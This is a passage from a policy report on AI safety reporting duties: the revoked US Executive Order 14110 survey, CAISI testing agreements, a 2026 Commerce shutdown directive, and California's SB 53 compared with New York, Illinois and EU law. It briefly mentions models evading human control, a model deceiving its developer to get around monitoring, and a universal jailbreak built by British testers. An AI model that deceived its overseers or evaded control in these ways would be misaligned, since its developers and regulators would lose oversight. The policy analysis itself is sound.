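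This criticism is fair for indicators about safeguards on a finished product but weaker for disclosure, because a developer can test an open model before release and publish the results, just as it could for a closed one. People who download a model still can't see how the developer trained it or what tests it ran. On the Stanford index, which gives a point for open weights, the five open developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but three of the best known (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) were in the bottom half. Mistral's own score of 18 was for a closed model.

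## What changed when the US federal reporting order was revoked?

The indexes can score only what companies publish. For about a year, the largest American developers also had to send safety information to the US government in confidence. President Biden imposed this requirement through Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Two months later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, but the timing alone does not show that the revocation caused the late and thin reports of that spring.

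### The duty to report

Section 4.2 of the order (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

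In practice, who had to report depended on computing power. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold.

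Companies above it had to keep the government informed about:

- current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to reduce the risks

Anyone with a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

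The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to include results only from tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence real or virtual events. The order did not tie the reports to a model's release date, and section 4.2 did not require companies to publish anything.

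The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. It also lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for studies of the industrial base. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce explained how AI safety fits this purpose. It said that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software would want to build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable. The government also had to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

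This legal basis also kept the reports secret, because section 705 of the Act bars Commerce from publishing what it collects unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce first sent out a single mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. On 9 September it proposed a rule that would have made the survey a regular requirement.

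Each quarter, a company would have had to tell Commerce about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. A notification due on 15 April, for example, would have had to cover plans up to 15 October. Commerce would then have sent detailed questions on the subjects in the order. The company would have had 30 days to answer and 14 days to correct any incomplete answers. A company that stopped training large models would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

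The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours or so a year. That is a small burden for companies that spend heavily on computing power.

Under the rule, the government would have learned about some models months before the public did. But reporting deadlines were tied to calendar dates rather than release dates, so neither the government nor the public was guaranteed a report by the day a model was released. If a company finished its safety tests in late April and released the model in May, its next notification would have been due on 15 July, and Commerce might not have received the test results until August.

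The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on Commerce's proposed rule. The rule was not yet in force when Trump revoked the order three months later.

### What companies had reported by then

Government documents show that companies answered the survey, but contain almost nothing about their answers. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (29 January 2024), a fact sheet, the White House stated that officials had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers to report safety test results. The survey was three days old at the time, so the fact sheet shows that the government demanded the results but not whether any developer had replied.

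The better evidence is from that autumn. According to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The proposed rule also refers to companies that had "already submitted complete information via the survey". None of these documents names a company or model, gives the number of replies or mentions a second round of the survey. The press release for the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the survey a "pilot".

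It is also unclear which models the replies covered. In September 2024 Commerce wrote that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", yet companies had already sent in red-team results. The likely explanation is that Commerce had surveyed companies it identified as developing or planning models above the threshold, and they reported on whatever they had tested. If so, some of the results were probably for models below the threshold.

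None of the information companies gave Commerce was public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government lost in January 2025. Commerce may have held detailed biology results for unreleased models, or only a few pages of generalities from each company. Transparency indexes would not have captured the difference.

The revocation ended the instruction to collect these reports. It did not repeal the Defense Production Act, and Commerce held its survey powers under an older executive order, so the government kept the legal means to impose the reporting duty again.

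### Did the revocation cause the late reports of spring 2025?

The timing fits. The disputes over Deep Research, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all date from the three months after the revocation.

The duty to report confidentially to Commerce could plausibly also have affected public reports in two ways. First, a company that has to write up its red-team results for Commerce has already done much of the work for a system card. Without that duty, the card becomes a separate job that staff must find time for while preparing the launch. Second, a company that expects regulation has a reason to show that voluntary reporting works. Companies had made their White House commitments to cover the period until binding rules arrived, and the revocation suggested that federal rules were not coming soon.

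Google and OpenAI gave other reasons at the time. Those reasons don't rule out the revocation as a cause, since a company is unlikely to say publicly that it stopped reporting because it no longer had to.

The order never required public reports, which is a more serious problem for the claim. Even if it had still been in force on 25 March 2025, it would not have required Google to publish anything that day. Public reporting was also patchy while the order was in force. The low scores that Wang and colleagues gave for reporting safety evaluations are based on what companies had published by the end of 2024, three weeks before the revocation.

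The revocation also applied to every American developer on the same day, but their reports did not all get worse. Anthropic published its long system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that same spring. OpenAI skipped the report for GPT-4.1 in the same week that it published one for o3 and o4-mini. The revocation cannot explain that difference, and OpenAI's view of which models mattered is a better explanation.

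It is unclear whether the order would have covered the models in question. The proposed quarterly rule would have excluded models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and developers disclose so little about computing power that outsiders often cannot tell whether a model exceeds that threshold.

Competition is a strong alternative explanation for any change in American companies' behaviour in spring 2025, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the revocation because both began on the same day. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the order, ending the companies' reporting duty, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model.

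Faster releases could have had the same effect by leaving staff less time to write each report. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 less than eleven weeks apart in autumn 2026 and still published both cards on launch day. California required a report at release by then, so this comparison is not a clean test of voluntary behaviour either.

Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

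- **Publication lags from 2024.** If companies were already publishing late, or leaving out experimental releases, while the order was in force, the revocation did not start the practice.
- **Developers outside the United States.** The proposed rule covered only US companies and people. If foreign developers' reports slipped at the same time, competition is the better explanation. If only American reports slipped, the case against the revocation is stronger.
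- **Internal release plans.** A Google schedule from December 2024 with a model card due on launch day would be strong evidence that something changed in the new year. Emails about why the card slipped would be better still.
- **The survey answers.** These would show whether companies were preparing test results for Commerce that they could have reused in public. The president can release them in the circumstances the Act allows, and nothing in the proposed rule would have stopped a company from publishing its own.

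Only the first two are open to outside researchers. On the evidence so far, the revocation probably did little to cause the missing public reports. It may have made companies less worried about the consequences of reporting late, but reporting varies too much between companies, and between launches by the same company, for a single federal decision to explain.

### What the government gets now

The federal government has since made several other arrangements to learn about new models or control their release. The first row of the table shows the old reporting duty for comparison.

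| Arrangement | Compulsory? | What the government gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey under Executive Order 14110, January 2024 | Yes | Companies' own test results, training plans, security measures, computing clusters | Confirmation that companies replied |
| Testing agreements with Commerce, from August 2024 | No | The models themselves, before release | Names of companies, number of evaluations |
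| Directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes | Control over who can use the models | Anthropic's account, quotations from the letter |
| OpenAI's limits on new models, June 2026 | No | A say in who gets access first | The fact that OpenAI agreed |
| Voluntary framework, August 2026 | No | Up to 30 days' access before release to selected partners | An outline in the executive order behind it |

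### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests AI models. It signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Voluntary testing therefore began before the order was revoked and continued afterward.

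On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that have agreed to let it test their models, bringing the total to five. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the agreements as covering every major American frontier lab, although Meta is not among the five.

These agreements go further than the 2023 order in one respect, because CAISI can run tests itself instead of relying on companies' descriptions of their own tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow testing in classified environments, and developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testers can use these versions to find out whether a model is incapable of helping with an attack or merely refuses to, which readers of Google's report on Gemini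 3 Pro could not determine.

But a company can decline to take part, and NIST's announcement mentions no duty to disclose training plans, computing clusters or the security of model weights. A government also learns about a model much later by testing the finished version than by receiving notice of the training run.

The public learns very little from the agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, but the announcement names none of the models and gives no results. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that later that month, people who followed the link to Commerce's announcement got an error message, and then a redirect to CAISI's website. The reason was unclear.

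### The directive on Claude Fable 5 and the request to OpenAI

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of new models before release. The order's review section states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two models by other means.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Officials first asked the company to pause the release, without success, according to an official quoted by Axios and again in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter citing national security. It ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic couldn't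 separate these users from the rest, so it switched off both models for everyone. It had ninety minutes to comply, according to *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), a set of requests for government records from the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

The government did not publish the order. The public learned of it from Anthropic's statement, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg only that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The text was still undisclosed when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared. A later essay on the Harvard Law Review blog quotes the part of the letter that requires a licence for each model.

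Lawyers disagree about whether export controls can be used this way. Rozenshtein thought the authority "plausible" but the facts "murky". The rules restrict the release of controlled technology to foreigners, and it is debatable whether a person who chats with a model receives the technology behind it. Rozenshtein suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a controlled item. The Harvard essay objects that the letter was about the models themselves and did not identify any such item.

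Commerce later restored access to Mythos 5 for selected "trusted partner" organisations, which it did not name. It lifted all controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the shutdown had hurt the cyber defenders who relied on the models.

This case shows that even a long system card published on time has limits. From launch day, outsiders could read Anthropic's reasons for releasing Fable 5. But without the government's reasons for stopping it, they could not judge whether officials had found a danger that the card missed or had interpreted the same evidence differently.

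In late June, OpenAI agreed to limit its upcoming models to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy says this followed informal negotiation, without any public order. The group's request does not name the models, but GPT-5.6 Sol was probably among them, since OpenAI released it to the public in July. An informal government request leaves even less of a record than a directive, because there may be no letter.

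### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 asked agencies to design a framework for reviewing models before release. Developers who take part can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, they give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom they choose with the government, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*.

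The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in this order resemble those in Executive Order 14110. The two orders select models very differently. The 2023 threshold was a published number of arithmetic operations, so a developer could work out in advance whether it had to report. The new threshold depends on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. This is a more direct measure of danger than a count of operations, and it could catch a small model with unusual hacking skills. But outsiders can't tell which models the government considers dangerous, and the new threshold does not depend on biological weapons risks, which were prominent in the old order.

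A senior official said the framework was complete by 1 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and Protect Democracy. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the framework's text, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using it. The White House also declined to name the companies that had agreed to take part.

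The government has a good reason to keep its cyber test secret, because developers could train their models on published questions and attackers could study the methods. That reason doesn't apply to a list of participants or a start date. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the framework while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Companies that have read it can plan launches around rules that their smaller competitors have to guess.

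On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the list of participants and the legal authority. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE, a voluntary scheme that the White House and three departments had launched in July to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. Agencies normally have 20 working days to respond to such requests, so responses would have been due by 4 September. By then, a coalition of groups from the left and right was also calling for publication. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

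## Which laws now require safety reports, and what must the reports contain?

The federal framework for reviewing new models is voluntary, but California and the European Union have binding rules. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a report by the day they release a frontier model. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and its reports go mainly to regulators. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will phase in its law between then and January 2028.

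SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models, and they reported in June 2025. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". An earlier version would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but a September 2025 amendment removed that requirement. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

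### Who has to report in California

The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Biden's revoked order used the same figure. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run.

SB 53 uses a fixed threshold for training compute, so it doesn't matter how a model ranks among its developer's products. This avoids the argument over GPT-4.1, which OpenAI called "not a frontier model" because its other models did better. But developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, so someone who finds no report for a model often can't tell whether the company owed one. Legislators seem to have anticipated this problem, because California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions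 every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies the law covers.

Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the safety duties apply only to large frontier developers.

### The transparency report

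A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying means letting anyone outside the company use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

Previews therefore have no exemption of their own. A limited release to selected customers is also covered, unless its main purpose is testing. Google could hardly have relied on that exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which anyone could use for free. The rule is close to the one British lawmakers asked Google to adopt in August 2025.

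SB 53 is less clear about upgrades because it does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report, so the company helps set the limits of its own duty. It could also argue that a setting like GPT-5 Pro, which gives an existing model more computing power for each answer, does not modify the model.

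Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns safety testing, so a company with $400 million in revenue could train a model above the threshold and comply without publishing any test results.

Large developers must add summaries of:

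- their assessments of catastrophic risk under their own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps they took to follow the framework for that model

A system card that contains this information is enough, so companies that already published one did not need a new kind of document.

These requirements cover part of what makes a report complete. A reader should learn which catastrophic risks the company assessed and what it found. But the company doesn't have to explain how it ran its tests, whether safeguards were on, what score would have changed its conclusion or who the outside evaluators were. Google's section on chemical and biological weapons for Gemini 3 Pro didn't name the testers and left out thresholds, yet it would probably have met these requirements.

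"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Helping a hacker who stays in charge does not obviously fit any of these, although companies test for it. The definition excludes bias, which the White House pledges did cover.

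Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This improves on the earlier pledges, which let companies withhold information without telling anyone. But a company that has to publish only a summary can leave out most details without redacting anything.

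### What companies tell the state in confidence

SB 53 also covers internal deployment, which the White House pledge on publication did not. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office must limit access to staff who need to see them. The law sets no minimum for what a company must assess, but the company's safety framework must describe how it manages risks from internal use.

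All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

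Incident reports are also confidential. The office will publish an annual report with anonymised totals beginning on 1 January 2027, and until then the public has no official count of incidents.

The state can also learn about problems from employees, who may be the only people able to compare a published summary with the original test results. The law protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally.

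The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own safety framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The penalty section mentions only large developers, so a smaller company must publish a report but faces no fine under that section if it doesn't. For any company over the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

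### How the other laws compare

The table compares SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the Illinois law, and the EU AI Act together with its code of practice. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the EU Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations; most safety duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
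| Public report due | By deployment | By deployment | By deployment | No fixed public deadline; report to regulator by market release under the code |
| Contents | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of risk assessments and results | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Under the code, tests, results, safeguards and reasons for accepting the risk |
| Reader | Public; state gets incidents and internal-use summaries | Same | Same | Mainly the regulator; public summaries where necessary |
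| Outside checking | No required audit | No required audit | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Independent evaluators under the code, with exceptions; regulator can test models |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
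| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The American laws are similar by design. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to her changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, removed the deployment ban and replaced the June text with one that follows SB 53 almost clause by clause.

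New York kept some differences from California's law. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, whereas California only requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and large developers will pay for it. They must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. A company needs the office's agreement to send its summaries on internal use less often than every three months. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. As of 10 November 2026, the start date was still 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*.

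Illinois went furthest by requiring independent audits of frontier developers. It became the first state to do so when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act, but the company may forbid copying or note-taking and require the review to take place on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

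The audit would restore roughly what California dropped from SB 53. The auditor decides whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, but does not have to repeat safety tests or judge whether the framework is adequate. Qualified auditors may be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

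In Illinois, large developers must file their first statements with the state from 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The act gives no separate date for transparency reports. They appear to be due from 1 January 2027, which Latham & Watkins give as the act's general effective date, so Illinois would require the reports a year before the frameworks they are supposed to draw on. This should matter little in practice, because large developers already need a framework in California.

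The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the AI Act covers more models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. These duties apply whatever the developer's revenue. The Commission published the code of practice in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

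A developer that follows the code must give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. It can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report at once. In the report, the developer must justify its decision that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions in which that would no longer be true. It must also include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from tests. Outside readers found this kind of detail missing from Google's biology section, and SB 53 doesn't require it. European regulators can therefore learn much more than readers in California. But the European public receives only a summary, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so it has no firm right to a report on release day.

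### Rules that companies write for themselves

All three state laws require the company to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework has to cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and internal use. The law doesn't specify the thresholds or the tests. A company can change its framework at any time but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

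In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach. They argue that if lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later rules. Some members of the group have since taken jobs at Anthropic and at the California office that receives the incident reports.

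Anthropic used numerical thresholds for biology in 2025 and switched to exercises with experts in 2026. This supports the argument about speed, because a law that prescribed the 2025 tests would have made companies keep running them after they stopped being informative.

The laws also make developers' promises legally binding. Nobody had the power to decide whether xAI's limit on lying covered its coding model. California's attorney general could now take a large developer to court over a similar dispute about a frontier model.

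But the same example shows the main weakness, which is that companies set their own limits. xAI chose 50%, and nothing in SB 53 would stop a company from choosing 80% or writing an exception for coding models into its framework in advance. Precise promises also carry more legal risk than vague ones, which could make frameworks less specific over time and leave outsiders worse off than they were under voluntary promises. New York's requirement to describe things "in detail" might help, depending on how the new office interprets it.

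The second weakness is verification. Singer and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify", but so far California's law relies much more on trust than on verification. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it does not provide for routine inspections of test results or require an outsider to compare a published summary with the original assessment. A violation may come to light only if an employee reports it or a company's own documents contradict each other. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

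The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. But public companies must prepare their accounts under common standards, so investors can compare them, and independent auditors check the figures. Frontier developers have no common standard for reporting a biology test. STREAM or something like it could provide one without specifying which tests companies must run, since most of its criteria concern how to describe a test. That would answer the objection about minimum content while keeping most of the flexibility that supporters of these laws want.

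### Federal proposals to override the state laws

The Trump administration wants a single national standard. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". In March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that would override state rules. Two attempts in Congress to do this had already failed (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). One was a ten-year moratorium that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025.

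These three laws have nearly identical definitions and main duties, so the usual argument for a federal override, that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules, is weaker against them than against state AI laws in general. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that the three appear to be deliberately coordinated. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

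In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development but require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That would be more outside checking than any of the state laws require. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

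A Senate draft from September is tougher on companies. It would give AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. Its effect on disclosure depends on what it requires companies to publish. A regulator with the power to block a model would need detailed test results, but could receive them in confidence, as the Commerce Department did under Biden's order.

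By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither draft, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The states have already planned for a federal law. California and New York can let companies report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. The voluntary reviews under Trump's June order do not include such audits.

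## Have reports improved where publication is required by law?

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect in California, and published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) the same day. By 10 February the Midas Project had accused the company of breaking the new law. The group had read the card and concluded that OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework. It did not complain that the report was late or missing.

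### Reports before and after January 2026

The table below counts a report as on time if it came within two days of the public's first access, and leaves out releases with uncertain dates. It includes ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched before the law took effect (*ChatGPT agent System Card*, 17 July 2025), and GPT-5.3-Codex, which it launched afterwards. It also includes GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released with a system card in June 2026, as a limited preview for a few partners at the US government's request.

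| Company | On time in 2025 | On time in 2026 | Summaries of severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | Ratings in the same three categories in both years |
| Google | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | Six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro; separate reports on severe risks since autumn 2025 |
| Anthropic | No exact dates | 2 of 2 | Detailed tests in both years |
| xAI | 0 of 1 | No exact dates | Scores without a risk rating (Grok 4), then tests under its own framework (Grok 4.20) |
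| Meta | No exact dates | No exact dates | Tests mentioned without results (Llama 4); later models not established |

The sample has 18 releases, 12 of them from OpenAI. Only OpenAI and Google have dated releases in both years. Together they published three of seven reports on time in the first year and six of eight in the second. If two more of those eight had been late, most of the improvement would have disappeared. The sample probably also favours punctual releases, because a published card usually has a date and a missing one leaves no record.

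OpenAI's record began to improve before the law took effect. Its problems with Deep Research and GPT-4.1 date from the first four months of 2025. After that, every OpenAI release in the comparison had a report on time except two Pro versions, GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. The law took effect between those two releases, with no visible change in how OpenAI handled them. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so OpenAI may have been preparing for the law when it released GPT-5.2, but such preparation is less likely to explain the on-time ChatGPT agent card in July, two months before the signing.

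OpenAI had also promised much of this voluntarily. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published with the April 2025 edition of its safety framework, the company said it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". It gave Deep Research as an example, although the system card for Deep Research had been weeks late. Also in April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying the model was not a frontier model. SB 53 adds a deadline and a fixed threshold for what counts as a frontier model.

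The risk summaries in OpenAI's cards look much the same before and after January 2026. The late-2025 card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* rated the model High for biology and below High for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates three models in the same categories and gives High ratings for both biology and cybersecurity.

The GPT-5.3-Codex card addresses each subject that SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise. OpenAI said it was treating the model as High for cybersecurity because it passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main tests. In one of them, the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI named the outside testers, including the security company Irregular and the British and American government institutes. It also disclosed that the British testers needed only about ten hours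 to develop a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that works on many different requests. But OpenAI had named outside testers and published ratings before the law required it.

The timing of xAI's change is more consistent with an effect of the law, because the Grok 4.20 card came out in April 2026. But xAI had already started publishing test scores by November 2025, and one later card is little evidence of a lasting change.

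The two known gaps from 2026, for GPT-5.4 Pro and the Deep Think upgrade to Gemini 3, may have violated a legal requirement that was not in force a year earlier. If either release was a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, its developer had to publish a new report by release day. If Gallagher is right that the Deep Think upgrade was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was a new model, and Google's report came a week late. No enforcement action over either release is known.

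### Did GPT-5.3-Codex lack required safeguards?

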